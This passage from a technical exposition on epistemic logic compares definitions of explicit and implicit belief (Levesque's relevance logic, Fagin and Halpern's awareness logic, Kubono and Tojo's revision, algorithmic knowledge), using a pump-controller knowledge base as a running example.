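- p and q, taken together, entail "p and q".

The last of these separates Levesque from Lorini, whose agents can explicitly believe both parts of a conjunction without explicitly believing the whole. The other three show that a system can explicitly believe, in Levesque's sense, sentences it has never actively considered. The controller explicitly believes "pump 1 is running or the tank is full of milk", and infinitely many other sentences of that form. It also explicitly believes the reversed version of its stored rule, even if it can only apply rules forwards. People do not always make these connections either. Hadley remarks that nearly any logic teacher has met students who believe "p or q" but not "it is not the case that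 both not p and not q".

### The cost of checking

Levesque had a practical reason for choosing this logic. Suppose a system considers possible every situation in which its stored sentences are true. Then its implicit beliefs are exactly the deductive closure of those sentences, and its explicit beliefs are exactly what those sentences entail in relevance logic. Levesque compared how long it takes to check each kind of belief.

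His result applies to sentences in conjunctive normal form. A literal is a basic sentence or its negation, a clause is a set of literals joined by "or", and a sentence in conjunctive normal form is a set of clauses joined by "and". The controller's store has three clauses:

1. p
2. q
3. not p, or not q, or r

Checking whether such a store classically implies a query in the same form is co-NP-complete, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every store and query unless P = NP. Checking whether the store entails the query in relevance logic takes time O(mn), where m and n are the lengths of the store and the query. For a store of 100,000 symbols and a query of ten, that is on the order of a million steps.

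The fast test checks whether every clause of the query contains all the literals of some stored clause. The store entails the query if and only if this condition holds. The query "if p and not r, then not q" becomes the clause "not p, or r, or not q", which has the same literals as the third stored clause, so the controller explicitly believes it. The query r is a clause with one literal, and no stored clause consists of r alone, so the controller does not explicitly believe r.

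The test is correct because, if a query clause contains no stored clause, there is a situation in which every stored clause is true but the query is not. In this situation, every literal outside the query clause is true and every literal inside it is not. Each stored clause is true because it has at least one literal outside the query clause. For the query r, p and q are each both true and false in this situation, and r is only false. Levesque's logic allows this because the truth of a sentence and the truth of its negation are independent.

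The test is fast because it never combines stored clauses, but for the same reason it misses r, which follows only from all three together. The pump controller doesn't need this restriction to be fast. Its rule has plain, unnegated conditions and a plain conclusion, and William Dowling and Jean Gallier showed in 1984 that a program can draw all the basic conclusions from a store of such rules and facts in time proportional to the store's length. Levesque's restriction saves more time when the stored clauses list several alternatives, such as "pump 1 or pump 2 or pump 3 has failed", because a program without it may have to examine a very large number of combinations.

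### Perfect reasoners in a weaker logic

Moshe Vardi objected in 1986 that Levesque's agents are still perfect reasoners who believe everything their beliefs entail, only in relevance logic instead of classical logic. Real people seem no better at reasoning perfectly in relevance logic than in classical logic. Vardi, Fagin and Halpern later made the point precise in *A nonstandard approach to the logical omniscience problem* (1995), which introduces a logic that treats negation differently and proves that agents in Levesque's structures reason perfectly in it.

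Fagin and colleagues keep the approach despite this. They concede that agents are still logically omniscient relative to the new logic, but hope that omniscience is easier to accept when the logic is weaker. In *Relevant Reasoners in a Classical World*, Sedlar and Vigiani similarly consider it more realistic to close an agent's beliefs under some weak logic than to close them under classical logic or impose no laws on them.

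Vardi's objection has less force against a computer than against a person. A program that runs Levesque's test can answer every query in conjunctive normal form correctly and quickly, so it is realistic to call it a perfect reasoner in this restricted sense. But its speed depends on that form. For sentences of arbitrary form, checking entailment in relevance logic is co-NP-complete too. Converting the sentences to conjunctive normal form first does not solve the problem, because it can make them far longer. For example, a sentence with 20 alternatives, each consisting of two different basic sentences joined by "and", turns into 2²⁰ clauses, which is more than a million. If explicit belief covers sentences in any form, a program may again be unable to work out its own explicit beliefs in a reasonable time.

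### Reichgelt's objections

Other researchers soon addressed two of Reichgelt's further objections to Levesque's logic. The logic cannot express "every" and "some", which Gerhard Lakemeyer began to remedy in 1986. It also cannot express beliefs about beliefs, because B and L cannot appear inside one another. Fagin and Halpern removed this limit when they extended the logic to several agents.

Reichgelt also found contradictory situations hard to understand. Levesque's situations are supposed to be like partial worlds. Worlds are consistent, so their parts are too, and no partial world should make a sentence both true and false. Reichgelt thought Levesque needed to explain better what a situation is.

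Fagin and colleagues suggest an interpretation that answers this complaint for their own, closely related logic. They treat a state roughly as a pair of databases, one for sentences recorded as true and the other for sentences recorded as false. When several people enter data, the same sentence can end up in both databases, or in neither. On this reading, a situation is a record of information, and records can be contradictory.

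But the interpretation does not explain why the pump controller fails to believe r. Suppose that its sensors all work and that nobody has entered any conflicting data. Levesque's logic can still represent this failure only by including a contradictory situation in S, such as one where pump 1 is both running and not running. The controller's stored sentences entail "r, or pump 1 is both running and not running, or valve 3 is both shut and not shut", so it explicitly believes this longer sentence. According to the logic, it fails to believe r only because it treats the contradictions as possible. The real reason is that it has not applied its rule, and contradictory situations are an artificial way to describe that unfinished inference.

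Reichgelt's remaining objection, from Fagin and Halpern, is that the logic cannot represent limited resources. An agent counts as aware of a basic sentence p if it explicitly believes "p or not p". p is then true, false or both in every situation in S. If the agent is aware of every basic sentence in a logical truth, that logical truth is true throughout S, so the agent explicitly believes it. A controller aware of 100 basic sentences therefore explicitly believes every logical truth built from them, including those that would take it centuries to verify.

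An agent with this kind of awareness also believes everything that its beliefs classically imply only if we exclude contradictory situations. Reichgelt makes the claim without this condition, but there is a counterexample. Suppose S contains only one situation, in which p is both true and false, q is true and r is false. The controller is then aware of all three basic sentences and believes everything in its store, but it does not believe r. Fagin and Halpern responded to the resource problem by adding a separate set of sentences that the agent is aware of, a proposal that Konolige criticised.

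Reichgelt tentatively preferred the syntactic approach, partly because it is easier to implement. One can build Konolige's agent by removing some rules from an ordinary theorem prover, whereas in 1989 it was unknown whether an efficient theorem prover could be built from Levesque's axioms. The O(mn) test weakens this argument for stores in conjunctive normal form. The pump controller provides a stronger reason for Reichgelt's preference. If it joins facts with "and" and applies its rule forwards, it will derive r but never the reversed rule, "if p and not r, then not q". Given those two inference rules, Konolige's model attributes to the controller exactly the sentences it can derive. Under Levesque's logic, the controller does not explicitly believe r but does explicitly believe the reversed rule, so the logic is wrong about this controller in both cases.

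## Fagin and Halpern: explicit belief as implicit belief plus awareness

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed a definition of explicit belief that uses ordinary possible worlds instead of Levesque's contradictory situations. They gave each agent a set of sentences it is aware of. An agent explicitly believes φ if it implicitly believes φ and φ is in this set. Their paper appeared in a preliminary version in 1985 and in full in 1988, and computer scientists, economists and philosophers still build on it.

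Fagin and Halpern wanted logics that suit people and machines with limited reasoning abilities. Such agents can fall short of logical omniscience for different reasons, and Reichgelt lists four that the 1985 version distinguishes:

- An agent may lack a concept. Someone who has never heard of personal computers has no beliefs about whether their price is rising.
- It may lack the time or memory to derive a consequence.
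- It may lack an inference rule. A person may not realise that "if φ, then ψ" and "not ψ" together imply "not φ".
- It may never put together what it concludes in different contexts. For example, a person may deny having racial prejudices in an academic debate and still act on them in everyday life.

### The three logics

Fagin and Halpern's *logic of awareness* extends Levesque's logic to several agents and to beliefs about beliefs. Every world is complete and consistent, but at each world an agent is aware of only some basic sentences, and only the truth values of those sentences affect its explicit beliefs. A controller that is unaware of r, "the tank pressure is rising", does not believe "r or not r", because neither r nor "not r" counts as true for it. However, an agent that believes φ and "if φ, then ψ" always believes ψ too. A controller that believes p, q and "if p and q, then r"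 therefore believes r, so the logic cannot describe a controller that has not yet applied this rule.

The *logic of local reasoning* gives an agent several frames of mind. Each frame is a set of worlds, and the agent believes φ if φ is true in every world of at least one frame. It implicitly believes whatever is true in all the worlds that the frames have in common. If a sentence about valve 3 is true throughout one frame and false throughout another, the frames have no world in common, so the agent implicitly believes every sentence.

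In the *logic of general awareness*, the awareness set can contain any sentences, not only basic ones. The definition of explicit belief as implicit belief plus awareness comes from this logic.

### How general awareness works

A model in this logic adds one thing to an ordinary possible-worlds model. Besides R(w), the worlds compatible with the agent's information at w, each world w has a set A(w) of sentences that the agent is aware of. Three conditions then settle what the agent believes at w:

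- Lφ holds if φ is true at every world in R(w).
- Aφ holds if φ belongs to A(w).
- Bφ holds if both Lφ and Aφ hold.

Fagin and Halpern placed no restrictions on A(w). It can contain a sentence without its denial, or "p and q" without "q and p". If there are several agents, each has its own R and A.

In the pumping station example, R(w) contains only the world where p, q and r are all true. Suppose first that the controller is aware of exactly the three sentences it stores, and then that it is also aware of r and "not r".

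| Sentence | Implicit belief? | Explicit belief, if aware only of stored sentences? | Explicit belief, if also aware of r and "not r"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | yes | yes | yes |
| q | yes | yes | yes |
| if p and q, then r | yes | yes | yes |
| r | yes | no | yes |
| not r | no | no | no |
| if p and not r, then not q | yes | no | no |

The third column fits a controller that has stored sentences but derived nothing from them. It does not believe r, nor does it believe the reversed version of its rule, which it would believe in Levesque's logic. The last column differs only because we added two sentences to the set. The controller's information is the same, and we have not assumed that it inferred anything. Awareness alone is not belief, since the controller is aware of "not r" but its information rules that sentence out.

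Leaving sentences out of A(w) stops an agent from explicitly believing every logical truth or every equivalent of its beliefs. But if R(w) contains at least one world, the agent still cannot explicitly believe both q and "not q". Reichgelt counts this as a limitation, because real agents do hold inconsistent beliefs. If we let R(w) be empty, an agent that stores both sentences explicitly believes everything in A(w). The controller in the last column would then believe both r and "not r".

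Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, gives an example in which the owner of a firm is considering whether to sell it to a buyer. The shares are worth $100 each. The owner is aware of a possible lawsuit that would reduce the value of each share by $20, and the buyer is aware of a possible innovation that would raise it by $20. Neither is aware of the event the other has in mind, and neither knows whether the event they are aware of will happen.

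The model has four worlds, one for each combination of whether there is a lawsuit and whether there is an innovation, and all four are compatible with each agent's information. The owner's awareness set contains only sentences about the lawsuit, and the buyer's contains only sentences about the innovation. In all four worlds the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit, so the owner implicitly knows this. The owner also knows it explicitly, because the sentence "the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit" is only about the lawsuit. The owner is unaware of the innovation in all four worlds, so the owner implicitly knows this too, but cannot know it explicitly, because the sentence "the owner is unaware of the innovation" mentions the innovation. Schipper finds such implicit knowledge hard to make sense of.

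### What "aware" can mean

Fagin and Halpern left the notion of awareness open so that a modeller could choose one that suits the application. An agent might count as aware of φ if:

- it is familiar with all the basic sentences that occur in φ;
- it is able to figure out whether φ is true; or
- it is able to compute whether φ is true within some time T, which makes explicit belief depend on a time limit.

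Whether the pump controller believes r depends on which meaning of awareness we choose. If awareness is familiarity, the controller is aware of r because r occurs in its rule, and so it believes r. It also believes the reversed rule, which uses the same basic sentences. If awareness is the ability to figure out the truth, what the controller believes depends on its inference procedure. A controller that applies its rule only forwards can work out r but may be unable to work out the reversed rule. If there is a time limit, its beliefs also depend on how many steps the inference takes.

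Awareness can also mean what an agent has in mind at the moment, as in Kubono and Tojo's *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025). A person reading a cookbook knows the colour of her smartphone only implicitly until somebody asks about it. Schipper suggests that awareness could depend on the order of search results, since people usually stop at the first satisfactory result and stay unaware of better ones further down.

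We can also let A(w) be the knowledge base itself. Every stored sentence is true throughout R(w), so the controller's explicit beliefs are exactly its stored sentences. Defining explicit belief as storage is therefore a special case of Fagin and Halpern's definition.

Kubono and Tojo separate these readings into two groups. "Awareness of" concerns which basic sentences an agent can refer to, while "awareness that" concerns complex sentences and can include being able to compute their truth. The difference affects which properties awareness should have. Anyone who can think about whether pump 1 is running can also think about whether it is not running, so in the "awareness of" sense, an agent aware of p is always aware of "not p". This symmetry would be a mistake if awareness meant that the agent had established a sentence as true.

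### Restrictions on the awareness set

Some restrictions on A(w) bring back part of logical omniscience. One is closure under subformulas, which means that A(w) contains every sentence that occurs as part of a sentence in A(w). For example, if A(w) contains the rule "if p and q, then r", it also contains p, q, "p and q" and r.

As Giordani, in *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief*, points out, explicit belief is then closed under implication. Suppose that an agent explicitly believes φ and "if φ, then ψ":

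1. It implicitly believes both sentences, so it implicitly believes ψ.
2. It is aware of "if φ, then ψ", and ψ is a subformula of that sentence, so it is aware of ψ.
3. It therefore explicitly believes ψ.

The pump controller is aware of its rule, so closure under subformulas makes it aware of both "p and q" and r. It also implicitly believes both, so it explicitly believes them. It still need not explicitly believe "pump 1 is running or the tank is full of milk", or the reversed rule, which is not a subformula of anything it stores.

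Reichgelt objects to the logic on a related ground. An agent that believes φ and "if φ, then ψ" can fail to believe ψ only if it is aware of the conditional but not of ψ. Reichgelt finds this counterintuitive. That is right if awareness means familiarity, because nobody can understand "if p and q, then r" without understanding r. But it is ordinary if awareness means being able to compute whether a sentence is true in a given time. The controller can confirm its rule by finding it in memory, but it has to combine three sentences to confirm r. A modeller who uses this second meaning should not require closure under subformulas.

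A stronger restriction makes A(w) contain exactly the sentences built from a given set of basic sentences. An agent's vocabulary then determines everything it is aware of. The agent implicitly believes all logical truths and is aware of those in its vocabulary, so it explicitly believes them. Likewise, it explicitly believes every consequence of its beliefs that its vocabulary can express. Schipper's axioms for this kind of awareness include both principles.

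A controller with p, q and r in its vocabulary therefore believes r, the reversed rule, and infinitely many other sentences. Unlike an agent in Levesque's logic, it does not believe "pump 1 is running or the tank is full of milk" unless milk is in its vocabulary. Schipper notes that the restriction is a substantive assumption, because a person who can think about each of many basic sentences may be unable to think about a very complicated sentence that joins them all.

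Economists have nevertheless used this restriction widely, because they want to separate a lack of concepts from mistakes in reasoning. The buyer in Schipper's example reasons perfectly about the innovation but has never thought of a lawsuit. Halpern and Rêgo (2009), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited*, also consider agents who are unsure whether they are unaware of anything. Their earlier logic, in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* (2006), could express that an agent knows there are facts it is unaware of, but not this uncertainty.

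For a computer, we would like to derive the awareness set from something in the program. Lorini and Song (2022) do this by computing an agent's awareness from its belief base, so the modeller doesn't have to specify it separately. Deciding whether a formula of their logic can be true is PSPACE-complete, as it is for Lorini's earlier logic. If we take the vocabulary to be the basic sentences that occur in the store, the pump controller is aware of r because its rule mentions r. This removes the modeller's freedom to choose the set, but it also commits us to saying that the controller believes r.

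### Defining awareness by belief

Under the vocabulary restriction, we can define awareness in terms of explicit belief if agents have perfect implicit knowledge of their own implicit beliefs and awareness. An agent is then aware of φ if and only if it explicitly believes φ or explicitly believes that it does not explicitly believe φ. Suppose an agent is aware of φ. If it implicitly believes φ, it also explicitly believes φ. If it does not implicitly believe φ, it implicitly believes that it does not, and hence that it does not explicitly believe φ either. The sentence "I do not explicitly believe φ" uses no basic sentences beyond those in φ, so the agent is aware of it and explicitly believes it. In the other direction, an agent that explicitly believes either sentence is aware of that sentence, and therefore of φ.

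The economists Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini adopted a similar definition in 1994, using knowledge instead of belief. On their definition, an agent is aware of φ if it knows φ or knows that it does not know φ. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) shows that this definition causes problems when beliefs can be false.

Suppose the sensor on valve 3 has stuck, so the controller is certain of q although the valve is open. On some accounts of belief, being certain of something includes believing that one knows it, so the controller believes that it knows q. It does not know q, because q is false, and it cannot know that it does not know q, because that would contradict its belief that it does. By Modica and Rustichini's definition, it is therefore unaware of q. But Fagin and Halpern require awareness for belief, so the controller does not believe q. The same argument rules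 out every false belief. Since knowledge bases often contain false sentences, a theory of machine belief should keep awareness as a separate notion or define it in some other way.

### Being aware of a theorem and doubting it

Giordani's main objection is that the definition can count an agent as explicitly believing an answer the agent is still unsure of. A mathematician who accepts the axioms of arithmetic may be trying to find out whether a certain sentence follows from them. If it does, the mathematician implicitly believes the sentence and is aware of it, so by Fagin and Halpern's definition explicitly believes it. But the mathematician is looking for a proof because they are unsure of the sentence. More generally, working on a problem requires being aware of a possible answer while being uncertain about it, and the definition rules this out whenever the answer follows from what the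 agent already believes.

In a simple version of the case, an engineer types "Is the tank pressure rising?" into the pump controller, and the program copies r into its working memory before it starts to look for an answer. If awareness means having a sentence in working memory, the controller explicitly believes r as soon as the question arrives, even if its inference procedure then crashes.

Giordani also discusses Gottlob Frege's belief in Basic Law V, an axiom about sets from which Bertrand Russell later derived a contradiction. Because the axiom is true in no possible world, Frege did not believe it even implicitly if R(w) must contain at least one world. If R(w) can be empty, Frege can believe the axiom, but then he also believed every other contradiction he was aware of, including obvious ones he would have rejected at once.

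One reply is that an awareness model is the modeller's tool for analysing the agent's situation and does not describe events inside the agent. *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures* (Belardinelli and Schipper, 2023) defends this reading. Agents could use such a model to analyse their own situation only if they were aware of everything in it. If somebody showed the buyer Schipper's model of the share sale, the buyer would presumably become aware of the lawsuit. On this view, the modeller adds r to A(w) when the controller meets the modeller's chosen condition for awareness, and adding it does not cause the controller to believe r.

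The reply succeeds if the condition is demanding enough. If a modeller adds r to the set only after the controller has derived it, a question from the engineer makes no difference. But awareness then means something like "has established", and what counts as explicit belief depends mostly on how the modeller chooses the set. If the controller's procedure never makes mistakes, everything it derives is already an implicit belief, so the requirement that Lφ hold excludes nothing. If awareness instead means familiarity or attention, the reply does not answer the objection, because the mathematician is familiar with the sentence and is thinking about it but still does not believe it.

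Giordani's own logic reverses the order of definition. It starts from a database of sentences that the agent holds true and defines implicit belief as whatever follows from them. The agent is aware of φ if the database contains φ, "not φ", or a note that it contains neither. Suppose the pumping station's controller stores p, q and the rule, along with a note that its database contains neither r nor "not r". It then implicitly believes r, is aware of r, and is in doubt about r. It does not explicitly believe r until it adds r to the database, at which point it must remove the note.

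This gives the right result for the mathematician and Frege, who can hold a contradictory axiom without holding every other contradiction. Giordani keeps the logic simple by giving the agent the same database in every world. To describe one controller that is unsure what another has stored, we would need to let the database vary between worlds, as belief bases do in Lorini's logic.

### Implicit beliefs with nothing explicit behind them

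Giordani also argues that implicit beliefs in the awareness models need not be consequences of explicit ones, which is how people usually explain them. Suppose the controller's awareness set is empty. It then has no explicit beliefs, and only logical truths follow from an empty set. But R(w) can still contain just the world where p, q and r are true, and the controller then implicitly believes all three.

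Levesque had already cautioned that more can be true in all the compatible worlds than follows from an agent's beliefs. Giordani proves that, for any arrangement of worlds and any basic sentence s outside the agent's awareness set, we can make s true at exactly the worlds in R(w). The agent then implicitly believes s, whatever else it holds true. The usual explanation is therefore only half correct. An agent's implicit beliefs always include every consequence of its explicit beliefs, but they may include much more.

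Calculating R(w) from the knowledge base restores the missing half if the agent is also aware of every stored sentence. The explicit beliefs then include the whole store, and the implicit beliefs are exactly what follows from it. The pump controller met both conditions in the table above, but the empty awareness set violates the second.

Another option is to drop the requirement that implicit beliefs come from explicit ones. A sleeping person has nothing in mind but has not lost the information they had when awake. Likewise, an operating system may suspend the control program and clear its working memory while leaving the knowledge base on disk. If awareness means having a sentence in working memory, an empty awareness set describes this program well. "Implicit belief" then means something like stored information and its consequences.

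Schipper has a deeper worry about implicit knowledge of things for which an agent lacks the concepts. It is as if Isaac Newton had said he knew the theory of relativity but was not aware of it. Some logicians reply that implicit knowledge is what the agent would know if it became aware of those things. Schipper thinks this is a mistake, because becoming aware of something can change a person's state of mind and therefore what they know.

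Belardinelli and Schipper continue the argument in an invented dinner conversation between an economist and a computer scientist. The economist complains that nobody can test implicit knowledge by observing an agent. Asking the agent about a sentence makes it aware of that sentence, so the test measures explicit knowledge instead. The computer scientist answers that the designer of a system often knows what information it contains and needs only a model to represent this.

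The economist's complaint is sound for people, but it matters less for the pump controller, because an engineer can read its knowledge base and work out what follows without running the program. In the kind of model that economists prefer, Belardinelli and Schipper take explicit knowledge as given and define a matching notion of implicit knowledge from it. They prove that this kind of model is equivalent to the kind that starts from implicit knowledge.

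### Konolige's case for sentences

Kurt Konolige, whose deduction model derives beliefs from stored sentences using inference rules, responded to the 1985 version in a 1986 conference paper, "What Awareness Isn't". William Rapaport, who reviewed the paper for the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, reports two objections.

One is that awareness sets spoil a useful feature of possible-worlds models. In those models, several principles about belief each correspond to a simple condition on R. For example, suppose that whenever v is in R(w), every world in R(v) is also in R(w). Then an agent who believes φ also believes that it believes φ. In Fagin and Halpern's logic, this still holds for implicit belief but not for explicit belief. The pump controller explicitly believes p, but it does not explicitly believe that it explicitly believes p, because the sentence "the controller explicitly believes p"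 is not in its awareness set.

Further conditions on the awareness sets can repair this, and Giordani lists several. It is enough to require that an agent aware of φ is also aware of "I explicitly believe φ", and that at every world in R(w) it is aware of at least the sentences it is aware of at w. These conditions are easy to add, but they partly confirm Konolige's point, because what an agent believes about its own beliefs then depends on sets of sentences as much as on worlds.

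Konolige's other objection is that the logic represents agents as perfect reasoners who consider only a limited class of sentences. He saw no reason to think that people or computers are like this. A real controller starts with a few sentences and derives more, rather than starting with everything that follows from its store and ignoring most of it. To decide whether r belongs in the awareness set, we may first have to find out whether the controller's procedure derives r. Once we know that, we can describe its beliefs without mentioning a perfect reasoner. Konolige's *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics* (1984) describes beliefs in this more direct way.

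Fagin and Halpern's logic can still represent such a controller. If the procedure derives only sentences that follow from the store, we can put exactly those sentences in A(w), and they will be the controller's explicit beliefs. Konolige's objection is therefore about explanation. It resembles Fagin and colleagues' complaint about lists of stored sentences, and an unrestricted awareness set is a list of the same kind.

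A procedure that makes mistakes is harder to represent. Suppose a programming error makes the controller conclude "valve 4 is shut" from "valve 3 is shut". An explicit belief must also be an implicit one, so to count this conclusion as an explicit belief, we have to remove from R(w) every world where valve 4 is open, although nothing in the store rules those worlds out. In the deduction model we could add the faulty rule, though Konolige assumed sound rules.

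There is a reason to attach awareness to sentences and not to sets of worlds. Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved in 1998 that no agent can be unaware of anything in a model that treats whatever it knows or is unaware of as a set of worlds, if four conditions hold:

1. An agent that is unaware of something does not know it, and does not know that it does not know it.
2. An agent never knows that it is unaware of a particular thing.
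3. An agent that is unaware of something is also unaware of being unaware of it.
4. An agent always knows what is true in every world.

Let u be the claim that the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit, and suppose that u is true. By condition 3, the buyer is unaware of u, so by condition 1 they do not know that they do not know u. But by condition 2, "the buyer does not know u" is true in every world, so by condition 4 the buyer knows it, which is a contradiction.

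Fagin and Halpern's logic avoids the result because two sentences that are true in the same worlds can differ in whether the agent is aware of them. An agent need not explicitly know a sentence that is true in every world if the sentence is outside its awareness set. The model therefore needs sentences as well as worlds, even if one shares Konolige's dislike of combining them. Not all later authors accept that the theorem settles the matter. *Unawareness and Implicit Belief* (Elliott, 2018) defends a model of explicit belief, awareness and informational content against it.

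### A revised definition of explicit knowledge

Kubono and Tojo's paper of December 2025 keeps awareness but no longer treats it as sufficient to turn implicit knowledge into explicit knowledge. Their main example is a geometry exam with the question "Is angle x 30 degrees?" To answer it, a student needs three facts:

- The sides of a triangle with angles of 30°, 60° and 90° are in the ratio 1 : √3 : 2.
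- An exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two interior angles that are not next to it.
- Angles opposite equal sides are equal.

Two students have learned all three facts, and both can see the diagram. One has all the facts in mind, but the other is not thinking of the fact about exterior angles and so cannot complete a step needed to reach the answer. Both implicitly know that angle x is 30 degrees, because this follows from what they have learned and what they see. Both are also aware of the sentence, because it is in the question. By Fagin and Halpern's definition, both explicitly know the answer, including the student who cannot work it out.

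Kubono and Tojo change which worlds count as alternatives for explicit knowledge. An agent cannot tell two worlds apart if they differ only in basic sentences that it is unaware of. This adds to the ordinary uncertainty that comes from lack of information. A world is an alternative if we can reach it from the actual world in one or more steps, each to a world that looks the same to the agent as the previous one for either reason. The agent explicitly knows φ if it is aware of φ and φ is true in every alternative.

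In the exam, the second student is unaware of the intermediate result, so a world where that result is false but angle x is still 30 degrees looks the same to that student as the actual world. In that world, the student would lack the information to rule out a third world, where the angle is not 30 degrees. We can reach the third world in two steps, so the student does not explicitly know the answer. The first student's awareness of the intermediate result blocks the first step.

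The same construction works for the pump controller. Assume that its sensors are accurate and that the rule holds in every world of the model, so that it can rule out worlds only by the readings for p and q. Suppose that it currently has p and r in focus but not q:

| World | p | q | r | Why we can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| actual | true | true | true | starting point |
| v | true | false | true | differs from the actual world only in q, which is out of focus |
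| u | true | false | false | at v, the readings for p and q do not settle r |

Since r is false at u, the controller does not explicitly know r. Under Fagin and Halpern's definition it does, because it implicitly knows r and is aware of r. If q comes into focus, we can no longer move from the actual world to v, and the controller explicitly knows r under both definitions.

On the new definition, explicit knowledge requires both implicit knowledge and awareness, but the two together are not always enough. Kubono and Tojo prove that their logic can express everything Fagin and Halpern's can, and more, and they give a complete set of axioms for it. They suggest applying it to a system whose implicit knowledge is the deductive closure of its knowledge base and whose awareness is the information currently in focus. The system's explicit knowledge should then be what it can infer from premises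 in focus, so a sentence that is in focus and follows from the whole knowledge base does not automatically qualify.

This answers Giordani's objection when an agent has overlooked a premise, but not when it has every premise in mind and has not yet drawn the conclusion. If p, q and r are all in focus, the pump controller explicitly knows r even if it has never applied its rule. Kubono and Tojo say they are describing agents who have finished reasoning, and they set aside cases such as a chess player who overlooks a checkmate because there are too many moves to search.

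## Explicit belief as what is stored or computable within a time limit

Kubono and Tojo's definition ignores how long an agent needs to draw a conclusion. We can instead make belief depend on how long the answer takes. A system then explicitly believes φ if at least one of these conditions holds:

- φ is in its knowledge base.
- If someone asked the system about φ now, its procedure would answer "Yes" within t steps.

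Suppose the pump controller needs two steps to reach r, "the tank pressure is rising": one to join p and q with "and" and one to apply its rule. If t is 2 or more, the controller believes r even before deriving it, but if t is 1, it does not. If its procedure can only apply rules forwards, it does not believe the reversed rule, "if p and not r, then not q", however large t is.

To apply the definition, we have to specify the procedure, what counts as a step, and the time limit t. Specifying the inference rules is not enough, because two programs with the same store and rules may try the rules in different orders, and only one may reach the answer in time. Konolige's deduction model avoids this complication by treating an agent as believing everything its rules could ever produce.

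### Origins of the definition

In 1985, Fagin and Halpern suggested a time limit as one way to understand awareness. Hadley turned the suggestion into a definition of belief, on which an agent believes S if and only if S is in its belief base or the agent could prove S from that base, using some logic L, within time T. The definition has some support in ordinary speech. If we ask a friend whether some carpenters are poets, she may pause for a second and say yes. She has probably never considered the question, but it seems natural to say that she believed this before we asked. If she needed much longer to answer, we would hesitate to say so.

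Hadley saw no need to restrict L to logics in which inference is always fast, since it matters only whether the agent can discover S in the time available. Even in the late 1980s, theorem provers could quickly prove many difficult theorems. A program with ten seconds to answer may therefore believe theorems that most people could not prove in a day.

The time limit also fits Kaplan and Schubert's observation that people say they always knew whether 12 is prime, but that they worked out the answer for 97. The longer people take to answer, the less likely they are to say they knew all along. Kaplan and Schubert rely on their sense of usage rather than a survey, but their examples are convincing.

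Doyle describes a similar division that was already common in AI. A system's manifest beliefs are the entries in its memory, and its constructive beliefs are conclusions it can readily compute from those entries and recomputes whenever it needs them. Most theories of ideal action require an agent to have infinitely many opinions. Constructive belief could let a computer meet this requirement even though its state has to be finite.

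With a time limit, the number of beliefs depends on how we count steps. Suppose reading each symbol of a question takes one step and the procedure must read the whole question before it answers. The procedure can then answer "Yes" to only finitely many sentences within the time limit, so a system with a finite store has finitely many beliefs. Hadley would welcome this result, having found it implausible that an agent with finite resources could believe infinitely many things at once, as agents in Levesque's logic do.

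Unlike the definition, Doyle's own theory treats stored sentences only as materials from which a system constructs its beliefs, and the system may override some of them. Suppose the pump controller stores the default assumption "valve 4 works" and a fault report that cancels it. By the first condition, the controller believes that valve 4 works, but in Doyle's theory it does not, because it does not base its actions on the cancelled assumption.

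### Algorithmic knowledge

Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994), made the agent's procedure part of a formal model. They divide an agent's state into local data, which is the information it holds, and a local algorithm. Given a sentence φ and the local data, the algorithm always stops with one of three answers:

- "Yes" means that the agent knows φ.
- "No" means that the agent does not know φ, which is different from knowing that φ is false.
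- "?" means that the agent cannot compute whether it knows φ.

The agent has algorithmic knowledge of φ, written Xφ, if the answer is "Yes".

The algorithm is part of the agent's state because the mere existence of a program that gives the right answer is not enough. At any moment the agent either knows φ or does not, so either a trivial program that always answers "Yes" or one that always answers "No" must be right. An agent that could run both still could not tell whether it knows φ unless it knew which one to trust.

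Algorithmic knowledge can be mistaken, because the definition allows the algorithm to return "Yes" when φ is false. Halpern and colleagues therefore say that Xφ, as defined, is a notion of belief. Pucella agrees in *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* and keeps the word "knowledge" only for consistency with earlier work.

Two further properties of the algorithm bring explicit belief closer to knowledge. An algorithm is sound if it answers "Yes" only when φ holds in every state compatible with the agent's information, and "No" only when φ fails in at least one of them. It is complete if it never answers "?". Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "?" is sound. If an algorithm is both sound and complete, the agent's algorithmic knowledge is exactly its implicit knowledge, so the agent is again logically omniscient.

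With a sound algorithm, algorithmic knowledge fits Fagin and Halpern's definition of explicit belief as implicit belief plus awareness. Let the agent be aware of φ if its algorithm answers either "Yes" or "No" to φ. Then Xφ holds if and only if the agent implicitly knows φ and is aware of φ:

1. Suppose the answer is "Yes". The agent is aware of φ by definition, and it implicitly knows φ because the algorithm is sound.
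2. Suppose the agent implicitly knows φ and is aware of φ. The answer is then "Yes" or "No". A sound algorithm answers "No" only if the agent does not implicitly know φ, so the answer must be "Yes".

Defining awareness this way answers Giordani's objection about the mathematician looking for a proof. While the mathematician's procedure returns "?", the mathematician is not aware of the theorem in this sense and does not explicitly believe it, even while thinking about it. Algorithmic knowledge can also describe the programming error that makes the pump controller conclude "valve 4 is shut" from "valve 3 is shut". We can say that Xφ holds and the algorithm is unsound, without removing any worlds.

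Halpern and colleagues assume that an algorithm finishes within one round, the unit of time in their model, and they tell modellers to split longer computations across successive states. We can add a time limit by running the system's procedure for t steps and answering "?" if it has not finished. A sound procedure stays sound, because stopping early only replaces some "Yes" and "No" answers with "?". If the procedure also finds every stored sentence within t steps, Xφ holds exactly when φ is stored or computable within the limit.

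In blackjack, local data and local algorithms both matter. A naive player's data are the cards in their hand and those showing on the table, and the player uses a simple rule to decide whether to take another card. A card counter also remembers cards from earlier rounds and uses a better method of calculation. The odds are against the naive player but favour a sufficiently skilled counter. Suppose all four aces in a single deck have appeared since the last shuffle. A player who remembers every card but has no method for using them knows implicitly that the next card is not an ace, while the counter can also compute this.

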